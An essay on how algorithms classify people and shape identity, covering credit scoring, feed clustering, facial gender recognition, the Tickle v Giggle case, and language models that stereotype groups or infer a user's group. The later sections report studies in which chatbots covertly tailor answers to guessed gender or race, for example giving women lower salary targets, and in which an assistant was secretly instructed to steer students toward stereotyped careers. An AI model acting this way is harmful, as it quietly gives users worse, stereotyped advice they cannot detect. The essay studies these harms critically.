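But when a loop runs only through people's data, they lose the ability to knowingly accept, dispute or subvert their classification. Dev can move to another cluster by watching something else, but cannot object that the first cluster was a foolish one. Farrell and Fourcade give the example of American credit. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race or marital status, and refused loans in poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining that anyone could see on a map. After the law forbade open discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores, and later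 to programs that use signals as weak as the average battery level of a phone. Racial disparities remain, but borrowers find them harder to see and harder to oppose together.

These loops also build on one another. Beer describes a "recursive society", in which programs sort conduct that earlier programs have repeatedly shaped, and considers how hard this makes it to study social life. Even in Dev's simple case, a researcher with only the viewing record could not work out what Dev would have watched if the site had started with a different feed.

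### Accounts of a new kind of identity

Some writers think that algorithms produce a new kind of identity, which a test designed for the old kind might miss. Cheney-Lippold (2011), in *A New Algorithmic Identity*, studied how marketing companies infer categories such as gender from people's web use. According to a post on The Society Pages, this is new because people usually see someone's identity and infer other things from it, whereas an algorithm infers the identity itself. The post gives reason to doubt that algorithmic identities free anyone from older social ones, since the two often work together.

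Cheney-Lippold's later book, *We Are Data*, calls the resulting categories "measurable types". Gandy's (2018) review notes that the book puts these types in quotation marks. A "terrorist" is anyone whose data match the pattern that an agency uses to identify terrorists. Such a person may become a drone target, whether or not they are actually a terrorist.

On this view, the woman whom Google listed as a man was a 'man' in the program's sense, because her browsing fitted the pattern, and the program applied its own category correctly. That helps to explain why a company may be content with a label that the person labelled finds absurd, since 'men' may buy razors whatever their sex. But it doesn't excuse the company once someone takes the label in its ordinary sense. An advertiser who wants to reach men and reaches her has misidentified her. 'Man' in the program's sense also fails the test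 for an identity of its own, because nobody identifies as one.

Bjerring and Busch focus more on how a program represents a single person. They call this representation the "statistical individual". It consists of the properties that place someone in a reference class (the set of people with similar values for those properties) and the further properties that the program infers from that membership. Many of these properties are "non-self-relatable", which roughly means that the person would leave them out of the relevant part of their life story.

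Bjerring and Busch's main example is ASTA, a discontinued program that estimated how likely unemployed Danes were to stay out of work for a long time. Its 50 inputs included the longitude of a person's home, the average time of day of their meetings at the job centre, and the number of social workers on their case. Few people would mention any of these in an account of their career. Even familiar facts can take on a different meaning. A man may regard his old overdrafts as the way he learned to handle money, while a credit-scoring program counts them as signs that he will default. Bjerring and Busch think he may feel no responsibility for the future defaulter the program predicts, and that such representations can be alienating.

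A difference between an algorithm's picture of a person and that person's self-image is not in itself a harm. A doctor may detect a disease from an enzyme that no patient would use to describe themselves, and few patients feel alienated by that. But patients can ask how the enzyme is connected with the disease, whereas a rejected borrower often has nobody to ask. Bjerring and Busch accept that a property can become self-relatable when people discover that it matters. For example, if banks announced that they scored phone-charging habits, some customers would soon form views about themselves based on how they charge their phones.

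As a program sorts people by more properties, each category contains fewer people. Fourcade and Johns remark that each person ultimately becomes "a category of one". Such a category cannot be a social identity, because it has no other members for the person to help or be proud of.

Fourcade and Johns argue that machine learning and social learning, the process by which people pick up norms and attitudes from those around them, now shape each other. Machine learning needs a constant supply of data, and users learn both to provide it and to look for themselves in the results. Snapchat, for instance, ranks a user's friendships, mostly by how often the friends interact online, so users see a changing list of who matters most to them. Programs can also score how gay or how Latino someone is, instead of classifying them as simply gay or Latino. No culture has norms for being 70% gay, so a score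 like this gives a person less to build a life around than a label does, and perhaps less to conform to. The evidence for the argument is examples from social media, which show that some people have these habits but not how many.

### The charge that models freeze categories

In *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), then researchers at the AI company DeepMind, make nearly the opposite complaint, that machine learning lets identities change too little. They describe identity as "autopoiesis", a term two biologists introduced for the way a living cell keeps regenerating its own parts. People construct identities and use them, and each activity alters the other. For example, someone who lives as a woman in an unexpected way slightly changes what others understand by the word. The researchers argue that in a machine learning system the influence runs only one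 way. Designers pick categories that suit the system's purpose and people cannot change them, so the categories and the inequalities attached to them become entrenched.

Lu and colleagues find three faults in the usual approach. First, it treats identity as discrete. For example, a dataset on racial bias in predictions of reoffending had six racial categories, one of which was "Other". Second, it treats identity as static. Their invented character Bob records himself as heterosexual in a survey at work but looks only for men on a dating app, so a single fixed label cannot describe him in both places. Third, it treats a label as a fact about a person's essence, although people work out together what the label means.

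The charge that algorithms freeze categories seems to contradict Farrell and Fourcade, who describe categories that adjust constantly, but the two papers are largely about different parts of a system. Retraining changes which people fall into a category and which behaviour counts as a sign of it. It does not normally change the list of categories a classifier chooses from. If the designer provided two genders, the program can move people between them for years without producing a third. Clusters are less rigid because the program forms the groups itself. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities", and Farrell and Fourcade suggest that one person's odd choices could in principle create another. The charge is therefore weak for opaque clusters, although it is strong for inferred gender.

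Lu and colleagues propose models whose categories would respond to the people in them. They are unsure whether companies that profit from profiling should understand identity better than they do now, but they hope a more fluid model could give people more control, or even make them "evasive, unprofitable subjects".

### Whether an unknown category can shape a self-concept

Opaque clusters may be flexible, but people cannot adopt a label they have never heard of, as Appiah and Hacking would both accept. Such a cluster therefore seems unable to shape anyone's self-concept.

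The usual reply is that the category can still change the options and examples a person encounters. A video site might, for instance, put 14-year-old twin girls with the same interests in different clusters because of a few chance clicks, then show one of them women repairing motorbikes and the other women putting on make-up. By 18, the first may think of herself as practical and the second may not, though neither has heard of her cluster. Appiah himself says that people make their lives from the options their society supplies, and feeds now supply some of those options.

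How platforms work lends some support to this. Farrell and Fourcade argue that invisible categories determine much of the knowledge people come across. Fourcade and Johns cite an observation that TikTok tended to recommend accounts whose profile pictures resembled the user's own, including in race. A user might get a narrow idea of what people like them do without anyone mentioning race. The London Review of Books essay also acknowledges a rival view of how people are made up, in which treatments, rather than ideas, change them. On that view, it matters little whether the twins know how the site has sorted them.

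The reply succeeds, but it does not show that algorithmic categories harm identity. Many things affect people's self-concepts without their knowledge. A school's catchment boundary determines which friends and teachers a child will have, though few children know where it lies, and nobody concludes that catchment areas are harmful to identity as such. The twins' clusters likewise do no harm unless they mislead one of them about herself or take away her say in who she becomes, and the motorbike videos may have benefited the first twin.

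The cluster is still worse than the catchment area in one respect, because it is harder to notice and challenge. Parents can look up the boundary, visit the school on the other side and ask the council to reconsider. Each twin sees only her own feed and, unless she happens to see her sister's phone, has no reason to suspect that their feeds differ.

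## When a machine assigns a gender, race or age

Gender, race and age differ from an opaque category like group 4,117 because people already have a view of which group they belong to, and so do those around them. A program that assigns someone a gender, race or age without asking can therefore contradict that person.

### How a classifier chooses a label

A classifier is a program that picks a label from a fixed list. Its designers choose the list, for example "female" and "male", then gather photographs that already have labels, often because someone looked at each face and guessed. The program adjusts its calculations until its answers match those labels as closely as possible, so it learns to reproduce the labellers' judgements, including their mistakes. For that reason, *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, examines how image databases define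 race and gender.

The program finds the face in a new photograph and measures it. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) describes some systems that use the geometry of the face and others that use skin texture or a 3D model. The program then gives each label a score, such as 0.7 for "female" and 0.3 for "male", and applies a threshold to reach a decision. Behaviour classifiers, such as OpenAI's age model, work the same way on records of what people do.

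Whoever sets the threshold decides which mistakes are more common. Suppose a chatbot has 900 adult users and 100 users under 18, and restricts everyone whose score for "minor" is above 0.5. It restricts 80 minors and 45 adults. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.3, the chatbot restricts 95 minors and 135 adults. It still classifies 860 of the 1,000 users correctly, but most of the people it restricts (135 out of 230) are now adults.

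A person classified by this process can't correct the program unless the company chooses to add a way to do so. If a stranger in a shop takes a woman for a man, she can correct him. The stranger also has more information than a classifier with a single photograph. Keyes cites research showing that people judge each other's gender partly by posture, dress and voice, and afterwards explain the judgement by physical features.

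### Three complaints about an assigned label

People may object that the label is wrong, that none of the available labels is right, or that the label is right but they had no say in it. The table applies these complaints to three invented people: a transgender woman, a woman with a Nigerian father and a Japanese mother, and a 25-year-old man whom a chatbot takes for a minor.

| Person | The label is wrong | No label is right | The person had no say |
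|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender woman | "Male" is wrong by her account, though some people would call it right | Not a problem for her, but it is for someone who is neither a man nor a woman | Even "female" makes her status depend on how her face looks |
| Woman of Nigerian and Japanese descent | "White" is wrong, and "Black" leaves out half her family | A problem if the list allows only one answer | She may want to decide when her descent matters |
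| Man of 25 | "Under 18" is wrong, and his date of birth proves it | Not a problem | A weak complaint, since nobody chooses their age |

The man's case is the simplest because everyone agrees on what would make the label true. People disagree about what makes someone a woman, so a person who knows all the facts about the transgender woman may still call her label correct. For the woman of mixed descent, "Black" and "Asian" are both partly right, and if the list adds only "Other", like the one in the dataset that Lu and colleagues criticised, that label gives no information about her.

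Appiah's account gives a reason to object even to a correct label, because people whose group is settled can still decide how much of their life to organise around it. The woman of mixed descent may want to mention her Japanese mother to some people and not to others. If a program infers her descent and a company fills her feed accordingly, she loses some control over these choices. Valentini's argument that people have an interest in showing others who they are also supports this objection.

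Still, people constantly judge each other's age, sex and race at a glance, and they rarely wrong anyone by doing so. Having no say in the label seems to matter mainly when something depends on it and asking would have been easy. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher’s nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* describes ticket machines in Berlin that used gender recognition to give women a discount for International Women's Day in 2019. The machines could have offered a button marked "I am a woman" instead. Some men would have pressed it to get the discount. Gender recognition avoided that small loss, but any woman whose face the program misread lost her discount.

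The Berlin machines could have caused several kinds of harm at once. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) sorted the harms described in 172 papers and other sources into five themes: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal. A woman wrongly charged full fare suffers an allocative harm because she loses money. If the machine fails more often for transgender women than for others, they also suffer a quality-of-service harm.

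Two of the representational harms concern the label itself. Denial of self-identification means that a system decides who people are without letting them say for themselves. This can happen to a woman whether or not she gets the discount. Reification of categories means treating groups that people have defined as if they were natural and fixed, as a machine does when it offers two genders and infers a person's gender from bone structure.

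Reification is the harder of the two to demonstrate. The ticket machine might strengthen a passenger's belief that a person's gender is visible in their face. An advertising label that users never see could hardly affect their beliefs, but it could still influence the engineers and advertisers who work with it. Shelby and colleagues collected harms that researchers had already described, so their list is useful for checking a system but does not measure how common each harm is.

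### What researchers found in gender recognition

Keyes examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Among those mainly about gender, over 80% treated it as purely a matter of physical features. Researchers had proposed uses such as alarms in bathrooms and changing rooms, but Keyes notes that most papers did not discuss what problem the technology was meant to solve.

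The papers show what researchers assumed but can't show how often products make mistakes. In 2019, researchers in Colorado tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on clear Instagram photographs of single faces. They took 350 photographs from each of seven hashtags and treated the hashtag as the person's own description of their gender. A "male" label therefore counted as correct for both #man and #transman.

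| Hashtag | Average share labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% |
| #man | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% |

Amazon's service did worst on transgender men, getting 134 of the 350 photographs wrong. Its developers could in principle have reduced that number by training it on more varied photographs of men. More training photographs would not have helped with the last row, because the services had only two labels and neither could be correct for any photograph in it.

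These figures describe products from 2019 and people who chose to post under a particular hashtag, so they may not hold for current systems or for transgender people in general. But they illustrate how high overall accuracy can hide much lower accuracy for a small group. Suppose 10,000 women apply to join a service and 100 of them are transgender. A program with the average error rates in the table would wrongly reject about 168 of the other 9,900 women and 13 of the 100 transgender women. Its overall accuracy would be 98.2%, but a transgender woman would be more than seven times as likely as another applicant to be wrongly rejected.

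Some of the labels also relied on stereotypes about dress. For a photograph of a transgender man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick, Microsoft's service returned "woman" and Google's returned "lady". In Appiah's terms, the link between lipstick and women is a statistical stereotype, accurate on average but wrong about this man. It can also be a normative stereotype if a man has to give up lipstick before a machine will treat him as a man.

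Keyes went further in the magazine Logic, writing that "You can’t actually tell someone’s gender from their physical appearance." This is too strong as a statement about averages, since the services were right about nearly all the photographs tagged #woman and #man. It is more convincing as a claim that appearance cannot overrule a person's own account of their gender. If the two disagree, measuring the face in more detail does not show that the account is false.

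Later researchers paid little more attention to the problem. *From language to algorithm* (2024), a review of 50 papers on gender and facial recognition, found only seven that considered transgender and non-binary people. The review criticises those seven for questionable assumptions, such as using medical treatment to measure how transgender someone is.

One proposed remedy is to give classifiers more categories. VentureBeat's *Study describes facial recognition system designed to identify non-binary people* (2020) reports that researchers affiliated with Harvard and the software company Autodesk assembled new databases so that classifiers could recognise groups such as non-binary people. Keyes, who was not involved, objected that the researchers alternated between treating gender as fixed and visible and treating it as more flexible.

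Non-binary people do not share a kind of face, so a program with a third label would have to rely on cues such as hair and make-up. It would label some non-binary people correctly for the first time, but it would also mislabel some short-haired women and long-haired men as non-binary. A longer list of labels works much better on a form, because the woman of Nigerian and Japanese descent can tick two boxes herself, while a program with the same boxes would still be guessing from her photograph.

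### Tickle v Giggle

In an Australian case about a women-only app, software and a human reviewer classified the same photograph in opposite ways. Sall Grover founded the app, Giggle, which had about 20,000 users by September 2021. According to the Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment, *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024), people joined by giving a phone number and taking a selfie, and software from the company Kairos assessed whether the face looked female.

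Grover had chosen a setting of 94%, which she said kept out most men while reducing the risk of rejecting women with poor-quality selfies. The judgment calls this figure an accuracy level, but it may have been a threshold, since a customer cannot choose how accurate a program is. Rejected applicants saw a message asking them to try again, and Giggle was not notified.

Roxanne Tickle is a transgender woman whose Queensland birth certificate records her sex as female. In February 2021 the software accepted her selfie, which gave her access. The judge found no good evidence that a person had looked at the photograph at that stage. Grover also checked the selfies of people the software had admitted, looking for men it had missed. Between 50 and 5,000 people a day were trying to join, and the judge thought Grover had probably fallen behind. When she reached Tickle's photograph, most likely in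 September, she thought it showed a man and blocked the account.

Tickle then struggled to appeal. Giggle no longer received in-app messages from users it had blocked, so Tickle emailed instead, signing as "Roxy". Grover apologised and offered to look into the problem personally. She then looked up the same selfie she had reviewed before, again saw a man, and blocked Tickle's phone number.

*Not a giggling matter*, a comment on the case by the law firm Sparke Helmore, warns companies against treating a "human in the loop" as a "compliance talisman". The warning is sound, but the case does not show that the software was fairer than Grover. The software admitted one transgender woman but may have rejected others. It would have been hard for anyone at Giggle to know, because the company received no notice of rejections.

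In August 2024 the trial judge ruled that Giggle had discriminated indirectly by requiring users to look like cisgender women (women whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth). He awarded Tickle A$10,000. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination because the evidence did not show that Grover knew Tickle was transgender when she removed her.

In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), decided in May, three judges of the same court, the Federal Court of Australia, disagreed on that point. The Sex Discrimination Act defines gender identity to include gender-related appearance, so Grover did not need to know. The judges found that removing Tickle and refusing to readmit her were each direct discrimination, and they raised the award to A$20,000.

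Grover and Giggle tried to appeal to Australia's highest court, the High Court (*Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, 10 September 2026). The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover’s appeal in transgender discrimination case* reports that the judges refused permission because the challenge had "insufficient prospects of success". The May ruling therefore stands.

The dispute also shows why an accuracy figure cannot settle every complaint about a wrong label: someone must first decide which labels count as correct. Grover accepts only sex at birth as a basis for calling someone a woman, so by her standard the software made a mistake and she corrected it. By Tickle's standard, and that of her birth certificate, the software was right and Grover was wrong. Kairos could not have resolved this disagreement however much it improved its program.

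By her own evidence, Tickle had found few people to connect with on the app and had lost interest in it for a time, so her loss was mainly that Giggle did not recognise her as she saw herself. The judgments do not suggest that Grover's decision changed how Tickle saw herself.

In its summary of the ruling, the Federal Court of Australia stressed that it was interpreting the Act and could not rule on whether the Act was desirable. Nobody had argued that any of the general exemptions applied, such as those for some sports and for services that can be provided only to one sex. The judges also did not have to decide what would have followed if the software had rejected Tickle. Their reasoning about appearance might extend to that case, since Giggle would have had the same policy of excluding transgender women. But they relied heavily on Grover's account of what she saw in the photograph, and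 a program cannot give that kind of evidence.

### Correcting a wrong age

An adult whom a program mistakes for a minor has an advantage that Tickle lacked, because the adult and the company accept the same proof of age. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users see their age category, and adults can correct it with a selfie or an identity document. Giggle's blocked users could not see how the company had classified them or send it new evidence through the app.

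A selfie is a less reliable way to correct an age than a document. It does not show a date of birth, so it can only support another estimate, this time from the face. A man of 25 who looks 17 could fail that check too and would then need a document. The document will settle his age, but it may also reveal things he would prefer to keep private. For a transgender adult, these might include a former name.

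An appeal also helps only those who use it. With the lower threshold in the invented chatbot, 135 adults had to prove their age. If a fifth of them didn't know how, lacked a document or didn't think it was worth the trouble, 27 would stay restricted. The company would see 108 successful corrections and might conclude that the system worked well. It could estimate the error rate better by checking the ages of a random sample of restricted users, including those who hadn't appealed.

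Some adults are more likely than others to need the appeal. Since OpenAI's model uses general topics of conversation, a teacher who often asks about homework might resemble a pupil. The consequences are fairly mild, because ChatGPT only withholds certain material. A landlord or employer who relied on the same guess could do much more harm.

A 17-year-old may also resent being correctly labelled a minor, but that complaint is about the rule on what minors can see. Users can't change their age by describing themselves differently, though they can reasonably argue that 17-year-olds should have access to more material.

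### When a purpose needs an assigned category

Child protection is the clearest case for assigning people a category without asking them, because some children will lie about their age to get access. That risk justifies giving users no say, at least where the material is harmful enough to warrant the check, but it doesn't excuse wrong labels. If anything, a company that won't take an adult's word has a stronger duty to offer another way to correct the mistake.

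Searching for a missing child is another example. The Root reports an argument that removing binary gender labels from all such systems might be unwise because the labels help in urgent searches. The child isn't there to be asked. Keyes explains that detecting gender first can greatly reduce the number of faces a program has to compare. But if the program labels a short-haired girl "male", a search restricted to girls will miss her. The searchers would do better to use the label to decide which photographs to check first, and then check the rest.

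Auditors who test a system for bias also need categories, because they cannot compare how it treats two groups without knowing who belongs to each. But they do not always need to assign people to those categories. The Colorado researchers used hashtags that people had chosen for their own photos, which is how they discovered that the services did so badly on transgender men. A company can likewise ask volunteers to state their race or gender.

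Sometimes an auditor has only old records and must guess which group each person belongs to. Since the guesses are used to calculate averages, nobody has to treat any individual differently because of them, and it matters much less that people have no say in their labels. But wrong labels can hide the bias that the audit is meant to find. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size. If the auditor mislabels a fifth of each group as the other, the apparent rates will be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14% and 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26%, and the gap will shrink from 20 percentage points to 12. Anyone who fits neither label will also disappear from the results.

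A right to name one's own group could reasonably require organisations to accept people's own description unless they have a good reason to check it, and then to let people offer evidence. It cannot let people settle the matter for everyone, because, as Appiah argues, a label works only if people roughly agree on whom it fits. A boy of 14, for example, does not become an adult by saying so. The Berlin ticket machines would violate this right because so little depended on the answer, but an age check with a workable appeal would not.

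Giggle is harder to judge by this standard. Grover had a reason to check, because men were trying to join. Tickle already had official evidence in her birth certificate, but it would have made no difference, because Grover rejected the idea that a person's sex could change. She did not dispute that the certificate was genuine. A right to offer evidence is of little use when the two sides disagree about what the evidence must prove, and in this case a court had to decide whose standard Giggle had to apply.

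## How language models portray groups and guess who the user is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict which words come next. These models can stereotype people without labelling them, whereas a gender classifier can only choose a label from its list. If a user asks about a group, a model may describe a single type of person and leave out the variety among real members. During an ordinary conversation, it may also adjust its answers to fit cues about the user's own group.

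Descriptions of groups matter because people may now get part of their shared idea of a group from chatbots. Answers adjusted to a guess about who the user is affect that user more directly, and the user may never know the answers were adjusted.

### Speaking as a member of a group

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) told four models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of 16 identities, such as a Black woman or a person with impaired vision living in America. They ran these tests in July and August 2023. The questions ranged from what life is like for members of the group to what the speaker thinks about immigration. The researchers also recruited 3,200 people. Some answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

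The researchers used the imitations to check whether a model speaks like a member of the group or like an outsider. For each of its answers, they found the most similar answer from a real member and the most similar imitation, and measured which was closer. They did this for four models and also used five other measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about life in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, prefaced its opinion on immigration with "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

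The effect was much weaker for White people on political questions, and it did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive. The researchers think the effect occurs because people rarely say who they are when they write, so a sentence that mentions blind people may well come from someone who can see. Replacing "a Black man" with a name like Darnell Pierre usually brought the models' answers closer to those of real Black men, though not for every model.

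The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the answer scale. They often wrote that non-binary people suffer when others ignore their pronouns, whereas the human participants included someone who uses both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

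Nobody can detect flattening from a single answer. Suppose 60 of 100 women think a policy is too strict, 25 think it is about right and 15 think it is too lax. If a model says "too strict" every time it speaks as a woman, each answer matches the majority view, but the views of the other 40 women never appear.

Wang and colleagues blame a training method that rewards the most likely text, but that cannot be the whole explanation. A model that learned the proportions correctly and picked answers at random in those proportions would say "too strict" only 60 times. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the problem to a later stage, in which developers train models to follow instructions. After this training, a model can describe the spread of opinion in a population but can't reproduce it by answering repeatedly. Someone who wants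 to know what women think may therefore do better to ask the model for the range of women's views than to ask it to speak as a woman.

Newer models still understate the differences within groups. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1. In five of them, adding a demographic profile brought the answers closer to those of real people on average, but only by making the model's answers for members of the same group more alike. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured how strongly models link a Dutch street dialect with the names of people from migrant families. The link was strongest in larger and newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

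### Picking up cues about the user

Implicit personalisation means a model adjusts its answers to a group that the user never mentioned. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied this using 14,000 simulated conversations with three small models. The simulated user asked for advice over six rounds, either about neutral things like bread or about things people associate with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men.

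The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model and predicts which group the model has associated with the user. After stereotypically Asian topics, the probe returned "Asian" for Google's Gemma 2 in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

The user would have had little chance of noticing this, because when the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when one user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

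Users who stated their group were sometimes still misclassified. In some conversations, the user said he was a man and then asked about hobbies that people associate with women, such as designing clothes. According to the probe, Llama assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the topics did not fit the stereotype of the stated gender. Roxanne Tickle at least found out that Giggle had blocked her, but these users would have seen only a slightly odd recommendation.

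In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked five small models for film recommendations after pairs of conversations that differed only in their demographic cues. Cues associated with children and with Black people, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa for the latter, changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White people changed them in none. Telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes made the stereotyping worse.

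White users may already be getting the answers that language models give by default, when they have no cue about a user's race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models to infer the race of users who had given no cue. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 answered "White" nearly every time, although "Unknown" was an option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually chose "Unknown".

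Most real conversations are not full of stereotyped topics. When Tonneau and colleagues gave the models earlier chats by real Black users, the models identified the user as Black less than 2% of the time. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested 24 pairings of a task with age, gender or race. They found significant differences between groups in 20 pairings when users stated their group in the message, in nine when the model saw real chat histories, and in one when it saw only a name in its background instructions. Experiments in which the user announces "I am a woman" therefore probably exaggerate the differences between groups in ordinary use.

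The choice of cue can reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on health, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the model appeared to favour Black users with one cue and White users with another. A company that tested its chatbot only with names could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that tested it with dialect.

A model can also give a group different answers without identifying the group. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that the topic of a realistic conversation predicts the model's later advice far better than any guess about the user's group. But women and men raise some topics at different rates, so the advice they get may still differ on average. OLMo 2 never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other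 models' advice. As with the adverts shown to group 4,117, giving different advice in this way is not treatment in Appiah's sense, even if the user gets worse advice.

But a model may detect a user's group and make little use of it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models that take spoken requests classified speakers' gender accurately from their voices, but this did not reliably change their recommendations. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that a stated demographic group changed a model's internal estimate of the user's expertise more than it changed the reading level of the answer. Probing a model's internal state alone may therefore overstate the effect on users, and testing a single feature of its answers may miss some of the associations it has learned.

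### The same request for career advice

Suppose two people, each with ten years' experience, send a chatbot the same message: "I've been offered a job as a marketing manager. What should I try to negotiate?" One account is in the name of Laura and the other in the name of Mark. Neither person has mentioned a family. The table lists some ways the chatbot's answers to them might differ.

| Difference between the answers | Is it stereotyping? |
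|---|---|
| The same advice in different words | No, since wording varies each time a model answers |
| Parental leave comes first for Laura, share options for Mark | Yes, if it keeps happening when only the name changes |
| Laura's target salary is $5,000 lower | Yes, on the same condition |
| Laura says she is expecting a baby, and parental leave moves to the top | No, if the same happens when Mark says he is expecting one |
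| Laura reads that some employers resent women who bargain hard | Not necessarily, but advising her to ask for less would apply their norm to her |

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, used 86,000 queries to test whether models' advice changed with a candidate's gender when qualifications and jobs stayed the same. The first study stated the candidate's gender explicitly. Men got salary targets $2,408 higher on average, and women received 80% of the suggestions to negotiate childcare support. The second study used four models and conveyed gender only through names and pronouns. Every model recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

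Each model also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. Remote work and parental leave tended to rank higher for women, and share options and help with relocation higher for men, though many of these differences were modest. The researchers asked 500 American adults which items they associated with a traditional breadwinner and which with a caregiver, and the models' rankings for men and women largely followed those associations.

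If a woman starts on $1,594 a year less than a man and both get a 3% rise every year, she will have earned about $18,300 less after ten years. This assumes that both candidates follow the advice and their employers agree to it.

Neither Laura nor Mark would notice anything wrong, because each item is sensible and neither sees the other's list. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, raises the same concern that stored names could lead to answers that reinforce stereotypes overall without any single user detecting it. Laura could change the name and ask again, but she could not tell from one repeat whether a difference came from a stereotype or from ordinary variation between answers.

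### From a pattern to a norm

These behaviours express different kinds of stereotype in Appiah's sense. The idea that a blind person's views on immigration depend on not seeing pictures of the border is a false stereotype. Flattening usually produces a statistical stereotype, because the answer the model repeats may be the most common one in the group.

The career advice also begins as a statistical stereotype. Women may care more about flexible hours on average, and Born and colleagues consider the possibility that the models simply predict this. They argue that applying an average to someone who has said nothing about her preferences is still statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They add that preferences partly depend on circumstances, citing research that found women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly conditions become more alike when people are reminded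 of the long-term cost in pay.

When a model bases advice on a pattern in a group, it also turns a description into an instruction. For example, the observation that women often ask for parental leave becomes advice to Laura to put parental leave first. The advice doesn't mention that it is based on her being a woman, so she cannot ask whether that is a good reason.

That makes the advice work like a normative stereotype, except that nobody will call Laura less of a woman if she asks for share options instead. The ratings also do not establish the social consensus that Appiah requires, because the 500 Americans said which role they associated with each item, not how women ought to behave. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) offers some indirect support for the comparison, since it found that models' answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. But that result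 concerns how models handle concepts in general and does not show that the models in the career study were following an ideal of womanhood.

### When adapting is considerate

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a chatbot should not always give everyone the same answer, because some questions require it to distinguish between groups. For example, the American military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gave both the same answer about it would misinform one of them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often treat groups the same as a shortcut. Ten models did better when they had to identify the relevant differences before deciding.

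In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. When the user mentioned being autistic, Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time, compared with 15.5% otherwise. Most of the models also became more likely to advise against dates, confrontations and new experiences.

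The researchers showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another complained that the advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Most would still tell a chatbot they were autistic if they wanted advice about other people, and Wohn and colleagues argue that a model that ignored this would seem dismissive.

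Some participants viewed the advice more favourably after reading the model's reasons, which mentioned the user's comfort. Their reaction is weak evidence that the advice was considerate because, as Neplenbroek and colleagues note, earlier research found that models' explanations can misrepresent how they reached their answers.

These users had chosen to mention autism, presumably because they wanted it to affect the answer, whereas Laura had only given her name. But mentioning autism does not justify every change to the answer, since someone who mentions it while asking about a date may want help with nerves, not permission to stay at home. The model could respond with a question about what the user wants before giving advice that assumes the safer option is better.

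### What the answers do to people

Most researchers in this area measure what models write and infer the effects on users. Born and colleagues did not study whether candidates followed the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) tracked users of personalised models over time, but the models were instructed not to speculate about users beyond the information provided. The study therefore could not show how people respond when a model guesses their group, which the paper describes as an important gap.

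In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate whose biography varied only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some with a neutral AI assistant, and some with an assistant secretly instructed to suggest stereotypically male jobs for men and female jobs for women. With the biased assistant, 71% of the students chose a job that matched the stereotype, compared with 45% of those who worked alone. Essays about women also contained fewer descriptions of ambition and achievement, while those about men hardly changed.

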